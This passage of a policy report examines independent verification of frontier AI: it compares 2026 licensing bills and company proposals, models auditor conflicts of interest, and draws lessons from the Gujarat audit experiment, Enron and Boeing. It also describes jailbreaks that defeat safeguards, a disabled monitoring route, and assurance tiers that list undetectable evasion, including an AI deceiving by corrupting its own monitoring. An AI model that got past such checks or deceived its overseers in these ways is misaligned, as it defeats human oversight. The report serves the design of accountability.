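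The main federal bill on licensed verifiers, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would do little for these researchers. It would make licensed IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed. The sponsors' summary of the bill mentions no protection for unlicensed researchers, although anyone could report a serious incident confidentially to the Commerce Department. California's ban on unregistered auditors probably doesn't affect these researchers, because it applies to "covered" audits, which examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

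### The 2026 proposals compared

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from that broader draft. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal in June. The table compares these with Fathom's model and the two state schemes.

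| Proposal | Status | Who sets the standard | Who licenses the checker | Who selects it | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026; the FRONTIER Act draws on it | CAISI, working with other agencies and outside experts | Director of CAISI | The developer must obtain the audit | Yes, if an attorney general persuades a court |
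| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July 2026; in House committee as of September | Congress sets a general test and the Commerce Department sets minimum rules | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The developer | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal, June 2026 | The developer writes its safety framework; government sets standards for evaluators | Possibly a government agency | The developer, with random assignment possible | Yes, under several of the options it offers |
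| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal, June 2026 | CAISI sets the audit method | Nobody | The developer selects its auditor; CAISI tests before release | No |
| Fathom's IVO model | Advocacy proposal | Government | Government | The company, from competing firms | Fathom wants a way to stop releases but leaves its form open |
| SB 813, California | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | The state sets criteria for IVOs but no required level of AI safety | Government Operations Agency | The company, if it wants an IVO | No |
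| Connecticut's pilot | Law, signed 27 May 2026; provisions phase in by January 2028 | The state | The state approves verifiers | The company, if it takes part | No; participation is voluntary |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

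This proposal is still the most detailed. A large frontier developer would need a yearly compliance audit to check whether it follows its own framework. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also need an adequacy review, in which a licensed IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the report first.

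The bill's safety test is looser than these procedures suggest. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A very useful model could therefore pass with more risk than a less useful one, and two competent verifiers could reach different verdicts just because they estimate the benefits differently. Each IVO would also propose its own benchmarks and methods, though the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate before granting a licence.

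The proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI leave more of the standard to developers. OpenAI would have CAISI decide how auditors work, which would settle how to measure safety but not how much is enough. Fathom says Anthropic wants CAISI to set the required outcomes, but the developer obligations in Anthropic's framework (2026) mention government standards only for evaluators. Under that framework, developers would write their own safety frameworks, and independent evaluators would give their own view of the remaining risk.

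Most of the plans let the developer choose its evaluator. A developer could then look for the most lenient licensed firm, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic's framework suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The FRONTIER Act would instead take away an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. This gives an IVO a good reason to report problems in writing. However, its immunity from lawsuits weakens its incentive to be careful, because victims of a careless assessment could sue only over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

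The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary limited power to stop a release. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order based on a new finding.

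A report of inadequate safeguards but no imminent danger would not stop anything by itself. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. Under the bill, later regulations would determine when a developer must make the repairs. In the GPT-5.5 case, a verifier could have reported the jailbreak and questioned the fix while the model went on sale.

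OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI's pre-release testing compulsory but would not let CAISI block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its markup of *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that developers could also release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to test on time. In September OpenAI went further and backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

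Anthropic suggests a range of powers for a government agency, from fines to a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It also suggests safeguards against overreach. The agency might have to go to court, for instance, or might be allowed to act only on specified failures and an evaluator's findings, not on its own assessment of the risk. The second limit would prevent some political abuse, but it would also leave the agency unable to act when a weak evaluator had missed the danger.

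### Should private firms do the work?

Supporters of licensed verifiers think government should set the goal and leave the testing to people who can keep up with the technology. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. A test that Congress specified in 2026 could be useless by 2028, whereas an IVO could replace its own test without new legislation. Freedman and Hadfield add that steady demand for verification would build a profession outside the AI companies, which now have most of the expertise. Several verification firms might also notice different problems and be harder for one administration to control.

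These advantages depend on a standard clear enough for government to enforce. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that there is little agreement about the key risks, and that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what assessors want them to. If nobody can easily tell a good assessment from a poor one, verifiers will find it easier to compete on price and leniency than on quality. Fathom itself concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones, yet the model relies on competition and would make checks compulsory where a mistake would be worst.

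Regulators and verifiers can also be captured, meaning that they come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable, especially if they depend on it for expertise or future jobs. California's law requires the groups that advise on its standards to include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, but they will have an interest in rules their employers already meet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises similar concerns about proposals modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, because those proposals assume that the industry would pay.

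The main alternative is for government to do the checking. Under ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), federal examiners would test models and inspect safety practices at every covered developer from the start. Accredited private verifiers might add to that work later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks a government-run system could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers.

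For the most dangerous risks, ARI's order seems better. Five companies are too few to sustain much of a market, and each would be such a valuable client that a verifier could hardly afford to lose it. The government could still hire specialist firms for particular tests, as long as it chose them itself. Its own examiners would need protection from political pressure and salaries high enough to keep them. The case for a market is stronger for ordinary products, where there are many more companies to check and a mistake is less likely to be catastrophic.

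### The shortage of auditors

All these plans compete for the same people. Freedman and Hadfield say that talent isn't lacking, because groups such as METR, Apollo Research, cybersecurity companies and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise. Anthropic is less optimistic and says that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. Both can be right, because these groups can have some of the skills needed without having enough people to examine every major developer continuously. If five developers each needed a standing team of ten, that would take 50 people, which is the top of the range Brundage and colleagues give for METR's specialised staff.

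Audit firms could supply people who know how to sample records and test controls, but fewer who can defeat a filter. Letting verifiers subcontract specialist work, as the FRONTIER Act does, would help bring these skills together, provided the subcontractors met the same independence rules. In the short run, those rules worsen the shortage of evaluators because many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies or own shares in them. Anthropic suggests a waiting period before such people could become evaluators, which would keep them out for longer. Governments could pay to train more evaluators before audits become compulsory. Anthropic's framework calls for public or pooled funding for new evaluation groups.

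The shortage could also delay the FRONTIER Act's strongest check. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire an IVO. Even if the department granted a licence on the day it finished the rules, the hiring deadline could fall about 18 months after the bill became law. A single qualified firm would be enough to trigger the deadline for every developer of that size, so all of them might have to compete for its time. If no firm with room for a client qualified, there would be no deadline, and only the yearly compliance audits would go ahead, because those auditors need no licence.

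## Who pays the checker and who chooses it

If a developer both chooses and pays an evaluation firm, the firm may lose years of income by reporting frankly on a weak safeguard. Being lenient may do it no harm, because the weakness might never become public.

### What an honest report costs

Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluation firm earns $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years, for a total of $5 million. Its testers find a serious way past a safeguard. If reporting the problem carries a 50% chance of losing the client, the expected cost is $2.5 million. If leaving it out carries a 5% chance that it surfaces later and costs the firm $20 million in damages and lost business, the expected cost is $1 million. The firm can therefore expect to be $1.5 million better off financially by not reporting the problem.

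In symbols, honesty pays only if

p × L > q × V

Here p is the chance that a concealed problem surfaces, L is what the firm loses if it does, q is the chance of losing the client after an adverse report, and V is the value of the client's future work. With the other figures unchanged, the firm's expected loss from reporting a problem equals its expected loss from concealing it if p rises to 12.5%, L rises to $50 million or q falls to 20%.

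This incentive can affect a firm's findings even if nobody there does the calculation or decides to lie. A manager may call a finding "moderate" instead of "serious", or end the testing a week early. The calculation also leaves out professional pride, which keeps many people honest. But it may understate the incentive to conceal findings in other ways. Other developers may avoid a firm with a reputation for strictness, and a small firm with $3 million in assets can't lose $20 million, so its expected cost of concealment is at most $150,000.

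Each of the usual remedies changes a different part of the calculation:

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the checker | q | If an adverse report can't affect the next appointment, the cost of honesty falls from $2.5 million to zero |
| Payment from a central pool | The company's control over the fee | Little, if the company still decides who gets the work |
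| A fixed term without renewal | V | By the last report, the firm has no future work to protect |
| A cap on income from one client | V as a share of the firm's income | Honesty still costs $2.5 million, but the firm can survive the loss |
| Repeat tests by a second team | p | Raising p from 5% to 20% raises the cost of concealment to $4 million |
| Fines or legal liability | L | Raising L to $60 million raises the cost of concealment to $3 million, if the firm can pay |
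| Bonuses for accuracy | Adds a reward for honesty | A bonus would have to exceed $1.5 million to work alone |
| Share bans and cooling-off periods | Private gains that the sum leaves out | Testers have no shares or job offers to protect |

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these remedies comes from audits of factory pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year field experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons and measure air and water pollution.

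The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their right to practise for filing a false report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

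The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

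Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

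The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

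About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, a fall that Duflo and colleagues put at 28% in a later summary. The clearest reductions were in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The proportion of readings within the limit barely changed. Plants seem to have cut pollution where an honest report was likely to get them punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 1.5 times over.

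The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of the estimated fall. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. Gujarat's government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

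Every plant under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show which part had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency could still attract business, even with back-checks.

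### How far the result carries over to AI

The conflict of interest carries over well to AI evaluation because it doesn't depend on poorly paid auditors or on pollution. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. An AI evaluator whose largest client is about to launch a model is in much the same position.

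The leading AI safety evaluators are mostly mission-driven nonprofits, and METR takes no fee that a developer could withhold, so we can't infer from Gujarat that 29% of today's AI safety evaluations are false. Conditions could move closer to Gujarat's once laws such as the one in Illinois require audits, because developers will then need a report even if they don't want to learn anything from it. A firm that offers quick, cheap and lenient audits may find many customers.

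AI safeguards are harder to measure than pollution. Pollution varies from day to day, but two competent teams measuring the same outlet should on average get similar readings, which they can compare with a numerical limit. Two red teams may get different results because one is more skilled or happens to try the right idea. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* also points out that a model may answer an identical request differently after an update, under other settings or at random. An accuracy bonus based on one repeat test could therefore penalize honest evaluators.

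Random assignment also works better when there are more auditors to choose from. More than 30 audit firms worked on the Gujarat plants each year, whereas a developer with a biological safeguard to test might find only two or three qualified teams. Each team would need time to learn the company's systems, and much of that time would be wasted if the team were replaced every year. For such complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A three-year appointment that the developer couldn't cancel would keep most of the benefit of random assignment.

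The greatest difference between Gujarat's audits and AI evaluations may be what happens after the report. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and it often acted on serious violations. Most AI evaluators report to developers that can release the model anyway. Better incentives for evaluators would probably make reports more honest in AI too, but there is much less reason to expect safer models unless someone acts on those reports. Even in Gujarat, roughly three in ten plants in the study filed no audit in a given year, and the reform did not clearly change that. Under a voluntary AI scheme, some developers would also go without audits, probably a larger share.

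### Enron and Boeing

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a rule against a firm depending on one client would not have applied. But the Houston partners who ran the account depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. A large accounting firm that moves into AI auditing could have the same weakness, so a sensible rule would cover the audit team's income and bonuses as well as the firm's income.

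The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. The act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this requirement.

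Congress raised both the chance of getting caught and the penalty for it. It also moved the hiring of auditors from executives to a committee of independent directors, but the audited company still chose and paid its auditor. Brundage and colleagues describe financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as having turned into "rubber stamping". This suggests that an inspector of auditors helps less than its creators hoped as long as companies choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

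The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, Boeing employed and managed these people. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A House committee later published the results of an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. A 2020 law gave the FAA the power to approve who fills these roles, but they still work for the manufacturer.

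The FAA had good reason to delegate, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than it could. AI regulators will have the same reason to rely on people close to the developers. A licensed verifier is more independent than a Boeing employee, because it has its own management and can have other clients. But a government licence alone would not stop the developer from replacing a verifier it found too strict. Embedded assessors raise the same concern because they spend long periods beside the developer's staff, so someone outside the company should pay them and decide when their posting ends.

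### Letting the company pay but not choose

It is fair for a developer to pay for checks on its products, and it can do so without choosing the checker. In the simplest arrangement, every developer pays into a pool that funds evaluators at rates fixed in advance, and a separate body with no stake in the developers assigns the work.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into. Philanthropy has covered the shortfall so far, but the plan calls it unpredictable and too small to support a large system of evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. The fund could start quickly this way, because the Forum already exists and its members can afford it. But the Forum belongs to the developers, and if it also influenced which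 evaluators got grants, they would have to please the industry as a group instead of one client at a time. The companies could also stop contributing after several bad results.

A compulsory levy would be harder to withdraw and would not have to be large. A 0.1% levy on a developer's annual revenue of $5 billion would raise $5 million a year. For comparison, AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage heads, planned to spend $13 million over two years on a staff of 14.

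Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They single out insurers and regulators because both want to know the true risk. But an insurer cares only about losses it would have to cover, and the losses from a large-scale biological attack could far exceed what any policy covers. Business buyers may care more about reliability in their own work than about misuse by strangers. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single model, since there is little evidence on any of them outside Gujarat. In January 2026, however, they called for progress towards alternatives by the end of that year.

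In September, the Federation of American Scientists published a more detailed plan, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. It would have Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees, which would also help new audit firms enter the market. The Federation complains that AI safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors", which is true of most private checks but leaves out the tests by AISI and CAISI.

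The clearinghouse would adopt the most important parts of the Gujarat reform, since developers would no longer choose auditors or pay them directly. Its weakness is that participation would be voluntary. A careful developer might join to gain public trust, but one with poor safeguards could stay out and save the fee. Buyers or insurers might pressure companies that stayed out, but a law requiring the largest developers to participate would be more reliable.

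Political control is another problem. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act as neutral technical experts, and it wants private auditors to do the testing partly for that reason. But the government would directly oversee the clearinghouse, so an administration that wanted to protect or punish a developer could try to influence which auditor that developer got. Published eligibility rules and a public random draw would make this harder. The draw could include every team that has the necessary skills and no conflict of interest, and the names of the teams not chosen could also be recorded.

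If only one team qualifies for a specialised test, the assigning body cannot choose a team at random. It could still negotiate the fee and appoint the team for a fixed term, which would keep the developer from threatening to cut the fee or end the appointment. The assigning body could also ask a government institute to repeat some of the work.

### Income caps, job moves and shares

Until someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator, narrower rules can limit the damage. In other industries, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees is typically considered a threat to the auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI evaluators can meet those limits, because there are so few frontier developers. A firm with five equal clients gets 20% of its income from each. It would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and ten to keep each to 10%. Brundage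 and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that evaluators could add clients outside frontier AI. This extra work should not include advising the developers they audit, since that would recreate Andersen's conflict of interest.

An evaluator who hopes to join a developer may not want to embarrass it, and someone who has just left one may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues or their own past work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a cooling-off period for moves in both directions. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, they would let a recent employee do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor but not lead the audit.

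They acknowledge that this exception creates a loophole, because the official leader could be a front for the subcontractor who does the real work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. A signature makes it harder for the leader to blame someone else later. Signing would help more if the report also named every subcontractor and described what each one did.

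Conflicts of interest from share ownership are especially hard to avoid in AI because so many experts have worked for a developer and received equity. If a tester owns $500,000 of a developer's shares and an adverse report might cut their value by 10%, the tester could lose $50,000 by reporting honestly, even if the evaluation firm lost nothing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Selling shares can be difficult while a developer remains private. Many people also own small stakes in AI companies through index funds, and banning those would exclude many people for little benefit.

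The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has published AEF-1, a baseline standard for agreements between evaluators and developers. The Forum's founders include METR, AVERI, the research organisation RAND, and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. AEF-1 requires that payment not depend on the result and that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. It also protects evaluators' freedom to choose their methods.

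AEF-1 makes the crudest kinds of influence easier to refuse. An evaluator can point to a common rule when a developer asks for special terms, and shared terms make it harder for the developer to find a more compliant evaluator. But a fixed fee doesn't stop the company from hiring someone else next year. Disclosing a conflict of interest is also weaker than removing it, because readers learn that a report may be biased but not by how much. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, but in *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding one with enough detail to guide an audit.

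The European Union may go further than a voluntary standard by setting common requirements for outside evaluators, which would be harder for a developer to negotiate away. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office asked experts what independence and qualifications it should expect from these evaluators under the EU's code of practice.

### How METR and AVERI pay their way

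METR and AVERI both rely mainly on donations. METR assesses developers' models and practices directly, so a developer could gain from influencing its findings. AVERI is mainly a think tank that studies how audits should work, though it also runs some pilot projects. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI does not intend to sell audits.

| | METR | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Money from frontier developers | None accepted | None among its listed funders |
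| Donations from developers' employees | Refused | Accepted from current and former staff below executive level |
| Free use of models | Significant free use from developers | Five companies have offered credits |
| Other funders | Foundations, individuals, AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office | Foundations, individuals, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company |
| Dealing with conflicts | Discloses in its reports any conflict it has not removed | Names funders and has no majority donor |

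METR's rule on employees is stricter than AVERI's, which suits an organisation that judges their employers. People who work for a developer often own shares in it, even when they sincerely want more oversight. Brundage presents donations to AVERI from such staff as a sign that insiders want accountability. That may well be true, but if AVERI's pilots became regular audits, it would have good reason to adopt METR's rule.

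AVERI has a different interest, because some of its funders could benefit if governments accept its arguments. That doesn't make the arguments wrong. The AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, donated because it sees audits as a way to check compliance with the standards it writes, and Fathom campaigns for licensed verifiers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill that will make audits compulsory.

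Free credits are harder to judge. METR uses them for evaluations, research and engineering, and used them in its inquiry at OpenAI. This work would be expensive at the usual price. Credits can't pay salaries or enrich anyone personally, and evaluators need to use the models they test. But a developer could withdraw the credits after a harsh report, and it also controls access to its next model. METR's refusal of fees removes the money from V in the earlier calculation, but V still includes the credits and the access.

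A rule could require developers to give every qualified evaluator the computing it needs for an agreed test, on the same terms and for a fixed period, regardless of what the last report found. The EU's code already calls for free access for outside evaluators of the riskiest models. General research unrelated to checking that developer should draw on a shared pool, so that no single company can threaten it. Until these changes are made, evaluators should disclose the value of any free credits in their reports, as they would a fee.

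A checker that is independent of developers may still depend on other funders. A foundation that worries about catastrophic AI risk may be more inclined to renew a checker's grant after an alarming finding than after a dull one. A developer could fairly raise this possible bias, just as the public can worry that a checker paid by developers will be lenient. It helps to have many donors and to publish enough evidence for people who distrust those donors to check the result.

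### Who inspects the checkers

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that would write auditing standards, certify auditors, review their work and revoke their credentials. The government would approve its standards, which would give it public authority. As a private body, it could pay more than a government agency and so compete with AI companies for staff. It could also run a public tracker listing each developer's stated policies, its lead auditor and the latest conclusions.

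A body that inspects AI auditors would need its own secure funding, for the same reasons the auditors do. It would also need to avoid going easy on them, because the people qualified to inspect AI auditors will often have worked with them. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than to protect people. An inspector that only checked whether auditors had completed the right forms would fit that description, because it would give official approval to audits that nobody had tested.

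Repeating some of the audit work is a better check. The inspector would pick a random sample of completed audits and have a second team repeat selected tests with the same access and on the same version of the system. In Gujarat, the colleges that did this had no prospect of being hired to audit the plants, so they had no client to please. A government institute such as AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff and doesn't compete for audit contracts, could fill that role in AI.

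The first auditor would have to keep a record that another team could follow, including the requests it sent, the model's settings, the replies and the reasons for each judgement. Developers would have to preserve the tested version, which they might resist because of the cost and the security risk. The second team should run each test several times to allow for chance. If the auditor reports that a filter missed 2 of 200 harmful requests, and the second team finds 4 misses with the same requests and the same system, the difference could easily be luck. If it finds 14, luck is an unlikely explanation, and the auditor would need to account for the difference.

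Repeating an auditor's tests can expose invented results, careless scoring and tests that nobody ran. It is less likely to expose a lack of effort, because if the auditor tried only easy attacks, repeating them will give the same reassuring result. The second team therefore also needs time to try its own attacks. If it finds a universal jailbreak that the first team missed, the inspector should consider how hard the jailbreak was to find and whether the technique existed at the time of the audit. An auditor might deserve to lose its licence for missing a well-known attack, but not for failing to predict a new one.

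Repeat tests may also lead auditors to report more accurately at plants that are not retested. During the Gujarat study's final round of back-checks, the researchers tested some plants under the old system too, where auditors had not expected it. Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that audit firms with a recently back-checked client then reported more accurately at other plants under the old system, apparently because they realised that those plants might be checked as well.

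AI allows an even cleaner test of auditors, because an inspector can plant a fault and know in advance what the auditor should find. The inspector could ask a developer to set up a separate copy of its system with the output filter switched off on one access route, then see whether the auditor noticed. The developer would have to keep real users off the copy and tell only a few of its staff about the fault. Auditors would then have to treat every unscreened route as a possible planted fault, and those who merely copied the developer's configuration records into their reports would fail.

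## What the checker may see and publish

An auditor can't notice that a filter is off on one access route if the developer shows the auditor only the other routes. Even if the auditor does notice, the public may never hear about it, because developers usually keep some control over what an outside report contains. The terms the two sides agree before the work starts therefore affect both what the auditor can find and what the public learns.

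### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three grades of access to a model. Black-box access, the kind most evaluators have had, covers only inputs and outputs, sometimes including the reasoning the model writes out before it answers (its chain of thought). Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the checker examine everything, including the weights, and retrain the model.

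Black-box testing is much better at showing that a safeguard fails than at showing that it holds, because a single dangerous answer refutes a claim that the model never gives one. If a tester sends 300 harmful requests and the system blocks them all, the true failure rate for requests of that kind could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The result also reveals little about other kinds of requests.

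An ordinary customer account is the most limited form of black-box access. Usage limits may leave the tester with too few replies for reliable statistics, and the tester can't see what the model could do without its safeguards. A developer can instead provide a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests, and let the tester switch the filters off. Suppose 180 of 200 harmful requests succeed on the helpful-only version without filters, 40 succeed on the normal model without filters, and one succeeds on the normal model with filters. The tester, who would have seen only the one success through a customer account, can now tell that refusal training stops most of the requests and that the filters stop 39 of the remaining 40.

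Grey-box access helps a checker estimate how often rare failures occur. A reply that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts probably won't appear in a test of 1,000, but a checker who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely that reply is without waiting for it. Access to the model's internal calculations also makes red-teaming more effective. With white-box access, a checker can test claims about stolen weights by retraining the model as a thief would and seeing how quickly its refusals disappear.

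Each step up in access also gives the checker more to leak. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and someone could misuse a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by letting evaluators run particular tests on the model's internals through a controlled interface, without holding the weights. Temporary accounts and a log of everything the evaluator does would also help.

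Even full access to a model reveals little about the company that runs it. METR could not have found the environment variable that disrupted Anthropic's monitoring by examining the weights, because the variable was in the company's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat information and time as separate from model access. Time has often been short. For example, Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

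The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these standards as black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively, with each level providing more information about the model. A developer could use this interpretation to argue that black-box access is always enough. Charnock and colleagues would reserve black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models, and expect grey-box access when a new model is much more capable than the last.

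### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who has the model's weights for two days may learn less than one who has API access for two months. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine access, time and methods in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They call their cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The last column gives their January 2026 forecasts of when each level would be feasible.

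| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | Can detect | Cannot detect | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; deliberate concealment | Already feasible |
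| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; safety cases, samples of logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
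| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. In the biological example, the company claimed that its filters screen every request in the app, the API and the partner's cloud. An AAL-1 auditor would send test requests through those routes and largely accept the company's word that there were no others. At AAL-2, the auditor would also sample the logs, interview engineers and check that the model under test matched the one customers use. An AAL-3 auditor could search for an unlisted route and keep monitoring after the report came out. At AAL-4, several independent teams would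 allow for the possibility that the company had falsified its logs, and also inspect the hardware.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 is a low minimum, and some other industries would not call it an audit. An auditor working at that level can be right about a company's main product and miss a riskier one, such as a version with weaker guardrails for a particular customer. Where a failed safeguard could kill thousands of people, AAL-2 seems the least a government should accept.

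Their forecast for AAL-2 now looks somewhat optimistic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies and drew on internal models and confidential information, but the assessment lasted only a month and any company could withdraw. Neither this assessment nor the other engagements described below clearly meet the full description of AAL-2, which includes repeating a sample of the company's own tests and confirming that the audited model is the deployed one. Anthropic has since given METR staff access like that of employees, which resembles the long-term presence in AAL-3. But an employee can't normally demand to examine any system or decision, as an AAL-3 auditor could.

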